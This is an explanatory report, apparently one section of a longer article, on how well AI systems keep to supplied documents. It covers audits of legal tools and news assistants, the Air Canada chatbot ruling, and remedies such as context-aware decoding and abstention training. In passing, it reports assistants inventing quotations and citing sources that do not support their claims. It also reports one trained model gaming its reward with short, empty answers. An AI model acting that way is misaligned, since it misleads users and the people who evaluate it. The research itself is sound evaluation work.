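Developers try to prevent the problem by giving the judge a kind of grounding instruction. The prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025) includes the line "Don't verify the correctness of the answer by yourself". Lee and colleagues tried a similar instruction on GPT-4o, telling it to rely solely on the reference. On the science questions with random references, the loss of accuracy shrank from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. The researchers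 read 50 cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had relied on its own knowledge over the reference.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 points on every set of questions, which suggests that this problem is not, as they call it, a fundamental limitation of AI judges. Newer models may do better still. The risk is greatest with the older and smaller judges that developers choose to save money. A developer can test a judge for this problem by giving it true, well-known facts that the passages leave out and counting how many it marks as supported.

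## Audits of products that answer from documents

Most detectors need access to the model's internal numbers or control over its documents, and people who audit a commercial product usually have neither. Instead, they ask the product questions and check its answers against the sources it cites. These audits show how often real products make statements that their sources don't support, but they usually can't show whether a statement came from the model's memory, because it would read the same either way.

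### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal research companies in the United States, sell RAG tools that answer lawyers' questions from the companies' own collections. In early 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that RAG reduced hallucinations in one of its tools "to nearly zero". The company said that another tool, Ask Practical Law AI, "only returns information from" a library written by its own lawyers, which is the behavior a grounding instruction is meant to produce.

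Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked three of these tools 202 questions between March and May 2024. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. The answers to another 70 depended on where or when a rule applied, 22 questions contained a false assumption about the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote a court's opinion. The researchers registered the questions before testing, so they couldn't pick questions they had already seen the tools get wrong.

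The researchers scored every response by hand. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. It counted as incomplete if it declined to answer or if its main claims were correct but had no citations. A reviewer who hadn't seen the first scores rescored 48 responses and agreed with the original score on 85.4% of them. The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete responses and is calculated from the other figures.

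| Product | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated, without incomplete responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | about 45 |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) notes that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when it had no documents. The documents therefore seem to have helped, although GPT-4's prompt also told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably discouraged it from abstaining. Westlaw's responses averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for at least one error.

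Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer. Its library contains articles about legal practice but no cases or statutes, so it often had little to answer from. Some of its refusals may be what a developer would want from a tool restricted to its documents.

These rates don't measure parametric leakage. If a tool states a correct rule from its training, the response counts as accurate when it cites a supporting case and as incomplete when it cites nothing. A tool that faithfully repeats a case from its documents counts as hallucinating if a higher court has overruled that case.

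An earlier version of the study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), looks for likely causes by comparing the faulty responses with the documents each tool had retrieved. Poor search results contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Mistakes in reasoning about the documents contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. Many other errors involved documents that didn't apply, such as a case about the wrong statute. The researchers had no category for knowledge from training, which would have been hard to identify because they could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages the model received.

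Some errors look like leakage but probably came from documents. Westlaw described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist, and the claim seems to come from a 1996 court decision that the tool had retrieved. In another response, it stated an exception to a legal rule without citing anything, but the same wording appeared in a Missouri case among the search results. The state's supreme court had since overruled that case on that point. The researchers suspect that Westlaw added citations after writing the text and left out cases marked as bad law. If so, a missing citation is poor evidence that a statement came from memory.

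Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both described the "undue burden" test in abortion law as current, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. The two errors may have different causes. Lexis+ AI relied on a case that described the old test. Ask Practical Law AI cited three articles that all discuss the reversal, including one with "Overturning of Roe" in its title. Its error is more likely to be leakage, because the model had probably learned the old rule from decades of legal writing. But articles about the reversal also have to explain what the court reversed, so the model could have read the old rule there and missed that it no longer applied.

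All of these results describe the products as they were in spring 2024, when Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4.

### A reporter's collection of documents

The legal tools selected the documents they answered from. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, supplied the documents themselves, as a journalist working on an investigation might. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. Their five questions ranged from a request for the main arguments for a ban to one for specific testimony with page numbers.

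The researchers compared three products in July and August 2025. NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents, cites them in its answers. The other two were general chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the version of ChatGPT that ran GPT-5. The researchers asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted only 100. One researcher then checked the responses sentence by sentence.

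Hagar and colleagues found unsupported statements in 2 of 15 responses from NotebookLM (13%), 6 of 15 from Gemini and 4 of 10 from ChatGPT (both 40%). The paper's results section swaps the Gemini and ChatGPT counts, but this doesn't change the percentages. Four more faulty responses would have brought NotebookLM level with the other two, so the ranking is weak evidence. Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's better result to its citations, but the products also use different models and handle documents differently.

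The tools rarely got a name or number wrong, though they invented several quotations. More often they added interpretation, for example by describing an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it mentioned its readers. They also presented opinions as facts, turning a senator's view of TikTok's dangers into a statement that TikTok was dangerous. In one of the most serious errors, ChatGPT described the proposed ban as a response to Chinese policy, which the cited document didn't mention.

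That last claim could be parametric leakage, since the model could easily have learned the argument from public debate about TikTok. It could also have come from another uploaded document, or the model could have made the connection itself. Turning a senator's opinion into a fact is a different kind of failure, because the information came from the document but the model left out who had said it.

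None of the five questions included an explicit instruction to use only the documents, so additions from memory would not have broken one. A reporter would still have to remove them. Facts such as names and dates are relatively easy to check, but it takes careful reading to tell whether an article makes an argument or only mentions it.

### Answers to questions about the news

The largest of these audits tested assistants that search the web for their own sources. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised it with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. For the resulting report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists rated 2,709 answers that the broadcasters had collected from the free versions of four assistants in late May and early June 2025. ChatGPT used GPT-4o by default, and Gemini used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Copilot and Perplexity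 gave users no choice of model.

The broadcasters chose 30 questions based on what audiences searched for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They didn't try to trick the assistants. Journalists rated each answer on its accuracy and sources, and on whether it separated fact from opinion, added opinions of its own, and gave enough context.

| Assistant | Any significant problem (%) | Significant problem with sources (%) |
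|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |
| All four | 45 | 31 |

Only 20% of the answers had significant problems with accuracy, so the 45% should not be read as the share that were false. The four assistants differed little in accuracy, with rates of 18 to 22%. Gemini did so badly overall because of its sourcing. In 42% of its answers, it gave no link to a specific page, and it often credited information to a broadcaster but linked to a different source or gave no link. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires started, Gemini attributed its explanation to CBC News but listed five sources, none of them from CBC.

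The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters added. One BBC reviewer complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation when the accurate answer was that nobody knew.

The results were somewhat better than in an earlier BBC audit of answers collected in December 2024. Among answers that the BBC reviewed, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, even though the first audit had used paid versions of three of the assistants. The questions and methods also changed somewhat between audits, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

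This audit has an important weakness as a test of grounding, because its prompts told the assistants to use a broadcaster's sources only "where possible", which left them free to use other websites or their own knowledge. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye was in the EU, Gemini answered and added that this was "a fundamental fact that is widely known" and needed no link to NOS. This may be an unusually open case of answering from memory, but the prompt allowed it.

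### Individual answers taken apart

A single response can contain several kinds of error, which an overall error rate does not distinguish. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named a case called *Luther v. Locke* and summarised it. The table lists each claim in its answer separately.

| Claim in the answer | Result of checking it | Kind of error |
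|---|---|---|
| Judge Wilgarten wrote the opinion in *Luther v. Locke* | The case is real, but Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion | Failed retrieval, then a false attribution |
| The opinion is notable | It is unpublished, and only one unrelated case has cited it | Overstated interpretation |
| The plaintiff appealed against Judge Ellis's decision but failed to pursue the appeal properly | This reflects the real case, but sits oddly with the claim that Wilgarten wrote the opinion | None on its own |

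The search probably found this case because its name contains "Luther". The model then accepted the user's false assumption and interpreted the document to fit it. The answer's main claim is false, but nothing in the answer suggests that the model used memorised facts, so this is not a clear example of leakage.

ChatGPT may have added its own knowledge when it answered a question from the Finnish broadcaster Yle on 28 May 2025. Yle asked, in Swedish, who the Pope was. Pope Francis had died in April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him, but ChatGPT's first sentence named Francis as the current pope. Its second sentence said, correctly, that Francis was elected in March 2013 and was the first Latin American and the first Jesuit to become pope. However, the citation led to Wikipedia's article about Yle, which has nothing to do with popes.

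The second sentence therefore contains correct added facts with the wrong source. An audit that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Both sentences match what a model would have learned before April 2025, so they most likely came from memory, though ChatGPT could also have read an old web page that it didn't cite.

Copilot's answer to NOS two days later also named Francis as the current pope, but then gave the date of his death. It cited the same Wikipedia article about him for both. If the model's training ended before he died, the date must have come from a recent source, while the claim that he was the current pope could have come from its training. But the model could also have misread the article, since a long biography of a pope contains many statements that he held the office.

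Perplexity altered one quotation and appears to have invented another when the BBC asked it why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it reported that the union's leader had objected to "drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000. The BBC article it cited gave the same figure, but her words were "savage pay cuts". Perplexity also attributed a quotation to the city council that the reviewers couldn't find in the cited article or anywhere else. Neither quotation was a correct fact recalled from training.

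These failures would need different fixes. Better search might have kept *Luther v. Locke* out of the prompt, and software could check quotations word for word against the source. Only the answers about the Pope look like the problem that a grounding instruction is meant to prevent, though this is uncertain.

### Newer audits and leaderboards

AI companies have replaced most of the models in these audits, so the rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for current products. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% from the broadcasters' audit.

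The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a newer series of audits in 2026. For the first, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers asked several leading chatbots questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The chatbots answered many reliably, but they sometimes gave outdated information as current, as ChatGPT had done with the Pope, and sometimes presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Full Fact didn't supply documents, so the audit couldn't test how well the chatbots would have kept to them.

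Grounding leaderboards cover newer models more often because they use software instead of people to judge the answers. They also put the document directly into the prompt, so a failed search can't cause an error. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard that tests whether long answers agree with a supplied document and contain enough detail to satisfy the user. The requirement for detail stops a model from scoring well by saying almost nothing. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first ranking with a score of 83.6%.

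A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) included grounding in a larger set of benchmarks, with separate tests of memory and web search. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, runs the rankings and keeps some questions private. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. Testing memory and grounding separately is useful because a model that knows a lot may still be bad at grounding.

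Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs a leaderboard that measures how often models add something the document doesn't contain when they summarise it. Vectara has moved to a larger and harder set of documents to challenge recent models. A blog post, Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), reports error rates on that set of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026.

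The summary test comes closer to measuring parametric leakage than the audits do, because it should count a statement as an error if it is true but not in the document. However, it counts these additions together with misreadings and inventions. Its software judge may also miss some additions, just as the entailment models missed errors when Abbas and colleagues tested them on changed numbers. Summarising is also easier in one respect than answering a question, because a summary can leave out whatever the document doesn't cover.

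### A chatbot that misstated its company's policy

A wrong answer about a company's own rules can cost a customer money, and the company may have to pay. *Hallucination-Free?* warns sellers of legal AI about the airline Air Canada, which a British Columbia tribunal found liable for negligent misrepresentation in February 2024 because of what its chatbot had told a customer (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

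Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022, after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which stated that the airline did not give the discount after a trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

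Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The correct page on the site didn't protect the company either, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

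Nobody established why the chatbot gave that answer, although people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have used a scripted reply or an outdated document instead of a language model's memory. The tribunal could decide the case without knowing the cause, because the statement was wrong, the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.

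## Trials of remedies

Developers can try to make a model answer only from its documents by changing the prompt, the way software picks each word, the model's training, or the checks on an answer before the user sees it. Researchers have tested remedies of each kind, mostly with documents that contradict what the model remembers. Fewer tests use documents that omit the answer, as in the Eiffel Tower example.

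### Quotations and other changes to the prompt

People often advise having the model copy out relevant quotations before it answers. This could plausibly work because each token depends on the text before it. A model that has just copied out everything the passage contains about the tower, with no date among the quotations, may be more likely to write that the date is missing. But it can still copy the quotations accurately and then add 1889.

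*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method, in which models attached an exact quotation to each claim as they wrote it instead of collecting the quotations first. Fourteen models answered 222 clinical questions from American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Software checked that each quotation appeared in the cited section, and a language model judged whether it supported the whole claim. If part of a claim had no support, the judge searched everything the answering model had read for the missing evidence.

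| Model | Claims with an exact quotation (%) | Claims fully supported by their quotations (%) | Claims fully supported after the search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Most of the unsupported material was added detail. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted gave only the dose and the purpose. The judge found the missing evidence for 316 of the 347 Opus claims with such additions. The other 31, about 5% of all its claims, are the most likely to contain details from the model's memory. GPT-5.4 had 6 such claims out of 536. These counts are rough, because the judge can miss evidence, and a detail that appears in a public guideline could still have come from memory.

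A prompt that explicitly required the quotations to support every point of a claim improved most models' results. Developers also need software to check the quotations, since 31% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the check. In *SEER* (2025), a benchmark for finding evidence of emotion in text, 12 to 16% of the excerpts that three small models returned were not in the original text.

Another suggestion is to give the model a separate, labelled place for outside knowledge. It could then mention 1889 without presenting the year as part of the document, or warn the user that a document looks wrong. This requires the model to distinguish its own knowledge from the document's, which should be hardest when the two agree. Supporters of this suggestion, and of extracting quotations first, usually argue from how models work rather than from measured gains. Developers should therefore compare answers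 with and without each change before relying on it.

Worked examples have improved results, at least on older models. *ELOQ* (Peng, Nian and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on questions that were closely related to a news article but that the article did not answer. With a basic prompt, GPT-3.5 handled only about 14% of them properly. Adding two examples of good responses improved every model, and GPT-3.5 the most. The two largest models did even better when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead. Wang, Ma and Kumar found that examples made no significant difference to Gemini 1.5 Pro, but their prompt already gave the model a set reply for missing answers, so the examples may have added less. Most of the models in *ELOQ* had finished training before the articles appeared, so the test, like *RepLiQA*, measures fabrication better than leakage.

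### Comparing predictions with and without the documents

Developers who run an open model can also change how it picks each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice at every step, once with the documents and once with only the question. It favours the tokens that the documents made more likely:

new p(token) ∝ p(with context) × [p(with context) ÷ p(without context)]^α

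The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. Taking logarithms turns the powers into multiples and the division into a subtraction. A logit differs from the logarithm of a probability only by an amount that is the same for every token, so the rule becomes:

new logit = (1 + α) · logit(with context) − α · logit(without context)

If α is 0, the formula gives ordinary decoding. The next table shows the results with α = 1 for three versions of the Eiffel Tower passage, using invented logits and only two candidate tokens for each.

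| Passage | Candidate | Logit with passage | Logit without passage | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misprints the date as 1899 | 1889 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| | 1899 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Gives 1887 for the start and 1889 for the end | 1889 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| | 1887 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Gives no date | 1889 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | "not", as in "not given" | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The method works as intended on the passage with the misprint. It raises the probability of 1899 from 27% to 88%, because the passage raised the logit of 1899 and lowered the logit of 1889.

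With the accurate passage, the method lowers the chance of the right answer, 1889, from 88% to 27%. The model already gave 1889 a high probability without the passage, so the passage raises that year's logit only a little. It raises the logit of 1887 much more, and the formula favors the year with the larger increase.

When the passage gives no date, the method may do nothing. If the passage leaves the two predictions identical, the subtraction has no effect and the model still writes 1889. A passage that made "not" more likely would help, but then the model's predictions would already partly reflect that the date is missing.

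Meta's LLaMA-30B answered "Two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, although its document listed three. Context-aware decoding raised the model's rate of following the passage from 9.6% to 37.7% on the swapped-answer questions that Longpre and colleagues devised. The largest version of FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, gained less, rising from 73.0% to 77.1%. With the original, accurate passages, FLAN-T5's score fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

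Lee, Park and Lim (2026) found the same trade-off in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, which tested six open chat models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Context-aware decoding raised the models' average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted known facts, but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it made 7.1% of the previously correct answers wrong. One passage listed "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice" in the film *I Love You, Man*. When asked who played the character, Llama-3.1-8B normally named Jones, but with context-aware decoding it answered "Zooey Rice".

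Lee and colleagues traced the problem to the second run, which removes the passage and the instruction to use it at the same time. They measured the two separately. Replacing the passage with an unrelated one changed the models' predictions about 22 times as much as replacing the instruction with its opposite, by the median across models. The instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory, so they could strengthen its effect without doing much harm elsewhere. Their method compares the normal prediction with two altered ones:

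new score = ℓ + 1.0 × (ℓ − ℓ with the opposite instruction) + 0.5 × (ℓ − ℓ with an unrelated passage)

The method gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but it turned 3.7% of the right answers into wrong ones and took 3.1 times as long as ordinary decoding. When the passage lacked the answer, the share of correct "unknown" replies rose only from 44.1% to 50.0%, so the models still answered half of those questions.

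A stricter instruction takes less computation than the two-view method. Telling the models to follow the passage even when it contradicted their own knowledge raised scores by 3.4 points on the swapped-answer questions and 1.2 on a second set. Adding the two-view method raised them by another 6.5 and 7.3 points.

All of these gains on contradicting passages came from repeating false statements more often. Given a passage in which Paige O'Hara played Captain Phasma in *Star Wars*, Llama correctly named Gwendoline Christie under ordinary decoding but named Paige O'Hara under both context-aware decoding and the new method. Lee and colleagues therefore advise checking passages from outside sources before using their method.

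Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, try to stop unhelpful passages from changing correct answers. In one example, a model correctly answers that the United States normalised relations with China on January 1, 1979, but switches to 1978 when given a passage about an announcement that year. Their method also runs the model with and without the passage, then compares the two predictions. If they are similar and the model is confident without the passage, the method uses the prediction made without it. Otherwise it normally uses the prediction made with the passage. It combined the two for only 1 to 2% of tokens.

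This method greatly improved on context-aware decoding in Tao and Agrawal's tests, but in the comparison by Lee and colleagues it averaged only about 0.2 points above ordinary decoding. It is also poorly suited to an instruction to answer only from supplied documents. If the passage omits the Eiffel Tower's date and both predictions favour 1889, the method by design uses the year from the model's memory.

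These methods all need the model's probabilities for every candidate token, which many commercial services don't provide. Tao and Agrawal could not run their method on GPT-5.2 for that reason. Methods that adjust internal components, such as the commit-abstain circuit, need more access still.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Training can change a model's behaviour without slowing down every answer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a reward that favours admitting ignorance over making an error. The model writes several responses to each training prompt, and a second model compares each response with documents from the web. A response earns 0 if anything in it contradicts the documents and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns 1.

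By that rule alone, a model should never answer. If it has a 70% chance of being right, answering earns 0.7 on average, while abstaining always earns 1. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the original model:

training goal = average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The penalty discourages changes to answers that the original model usually got right. When β was too low, the model got its reward by writing very short, uninformative responses.

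After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It did not learn more facts, since the share of all questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%. The share it answered wrongly fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. In biographies, the average number of claims likewise fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed. The model's average score on ten tests of other abilities stayed about the same.

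These are large gains against fabrication, but the reward doesn't discourage parametric leakage. The model answered the PopQA questions without documents, and in training the documents were used only to check whether a response was true. A response that gave the date 1889 when the passage had no date would earn the full reward, because no document contradicts it.

### Training a model to trust its documents or its memory

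Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that instruction tuning with documents made models stay closer to the documents they were given. Bi, Huang and colleagues trained models for the same purpose in *Context-DPO* (2025), which also introduced ConFiQA, a test set of false passages.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) used ConFiQA for the opposite purpose. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, trains a model to give the true answer even if the passage is false. The model first answers a question from memory, then answers it again with the passage. The training software also measures how probable the answer from memory is when the passage is in the prompt. If that answer is correct, training raises this probability. Wrong answers from memory get a reduced penalty, because otherwise the model would soon learn to rely on the passage every time.

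The next table gives the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that were correct. The column for ordinary training shows the same model after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers but lacked the special treatment of memory.

| Passage | No documents (%) | Documents, no extra training (%) | Ordinary training (%) | Knowledgeable-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one-step questions | 31.7 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
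| Correct, multi-step questions | 27.7 | 65.7 | 77.6 | 75.1 |
| False, one-step questions | 32.3 | 11.3 | 26.0 | 29.4 |
| False, multi-step questions | 25.9 | 13.5 | 26.9 | 43.9 |
| Irrelevant, medical questions | 64.5 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 67.6 |

The method helped most with false passages and multi-step questions. On one-step questions with false passages, the model would still have done slightly better with no documents. With correct passages, the method lowered Qwen's scores slightly and Llama-3.1-8B's more, with Llama scoring 4.3 points lower on multi-step questions than it did after ordinary training.

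Lee, Park and Lim also tested their decoding method on false passages from ConFiQA, but they counted the passage's false answer as correct, whereas the tests of Knowledgeable-R1 counted it as wrong. A model that gives the false answer more often therefore scores higher under the first standard and lower under the second.

The designers disagree because they have different uses in mind. If a customer asks about a contract's notice period, the correct answer is the one in the contract, and a model should never override it. If a system searches the open web, some pages will be false, and a model that repeats them despite its own correct knowledge doesn't help someone who wants the truth. Documents can also be newer than the model's training, which is why even Knowledgeable-R1 gives the passage some preference when both answers are correct.

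A model's overall accuracy doesn't show which habit it has learned. A model trained like Knowledgeable-R1 is a risky choice for a system instructed to answer only from supplied documents, because its training rewards it for departing from the documents when its own knowledge contradicts them.

### Checks outside the model

Developers can also leave the model alone and block answers that look poorly supported. The gate in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* needs only the model's text, so it works with commercial models. It calculates a support deficit from three measurements between 0 and 1:

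S = 1 − (A + P + C) ÷ 3

A is the agreement among three responses to the same question. P is the overlap between responses to the original question and to a reworded one. C is the share of the response's main words that appear in the supplied context. The gate blocks the response if S is above 0.55.

This formula lets through facts that the model remembers well. If the model gives the same answer every time, A and P are both 1. Even if none of the answer's words appear in the passage, so that C is 0, S is only 1 − 2 ÷ 3, or 0.33. The gate detects unstable answers, so it misses 1889, which the model recalls very consistently.

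The study tested the gate on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models. The table shows how often each model gave an unsupported or wrong answer.

| Model | Neither (%) | Instruction to abstain (%) | Gate (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 | 6 | 24 | 4 |

The gate did worst when two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, and the gate accepted 7 of 10 such answers. Adding the gate to the instruction improved only GPT-3.5-turbo, by one question out of 50. It helped that model more in the separate test of 100 questions with no supporting text, where it raised abstentions from 62 to 100. The combined system needs about 22 model calls per question, which is hard to justify for a model that already follows the instruction. The checks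 in GRAB-RAG that compare answers with and without the passages need fewer calls, but they rejected many good answers.

A checker can instead test each citation against its source. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tried a stricter prompt that told models checking legal citations to look for the quoted words on the cited page, and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 caught 87.0% of the hard-to-spot bad citations in a set of legal briefs, up from 51.5%, but it also rejected 30.8% of the good ones, up from 16.1%. Like the entailment checks, this method tests whether a source supports a claim, not whether the model took the claim from it, and detectors for the latter are still weak.

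The surest way to keep a model's own knowledge out of an answer is to quote the documents instead of letting the model write. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for research papers on language technology that returns only exact excerpts. A small model with 150 million weights reads each passage that the search finds and marks the words that help answer the question, which the system then displays unchanged. Because the system can only display words from the passage, it can't add the date 1889 to a passage about the Eiffel Tower that omits it.

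The small model can still choose the wrong excerpt. The researchers tested it on 100 pairs of queries and passages in which they had marked the relevant text themselves. Of the words it returned, 65.4% were relevant, and it found 45.4% of the relevant words. The best general language model found 53.8% of the relevant words, but only 44.5% of the words it returned were relevant. These percentages are rough because the test used only 20 different queries. One query was about how many training examples remained after researchers had reduced a hate-speech dataset. A retrieved passage described such a dataset in detail but did not mention any reduction. The small model correctly returned nothing, while four of the other versions tested returned irrelevant text.

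The paper's title describes the system as "hallucination-free", which is true in the sense that it doesn't invent text. But an excerpt can still mislead a reader if it is outdated, false or missing an exception stated in the next paragraph. The system also can't calculate a completion date from a start date and a duration, or explain how two documents fit together. These limits may be acceptable for looking up a notice period or a dosage, because the reader needs the exact wording anyway.

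The next table lists the main gain and drawback of each remedy. The gains come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Measured gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instruction to follow the passage | Memory overrides the passage | 1.2 to 3.4 points | Repeats errors in the passage |
| Exact quotation with each claim | Readers can't check claims easily | Claude Opus 5 quoted for 98.0% of claims, but fully supported only 37.1% | Longer answers; software must check the quotations |
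| Context-aware decoding | Memory overrides the passage | 7.8 points | Loses 2.1 points on ordinary passages; runs the model twice |
| Two-view decoding | Memory overrides the passage | 7.2 points, and 0.8 on ordinary passages | Takes 3.1 times as long |
| Reward for abstaining | Fabrication | Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% | Extra training; slightly fewer correct answers |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | False passages override correct memory | Correct answers rose from 13.5% to 43.9% on multi-step questions | Extra training; encourages departures from the documents |
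| Gate added to an instruction | Unstable answers | 6% to 4% errors for GPT-3.5-turbo, none for GPT-4o | About 22 calls per question |
| Exact excerpts only | Any added text | Rules out added text by design | Found 45.4% of the relevant words; can't combine or calculate |
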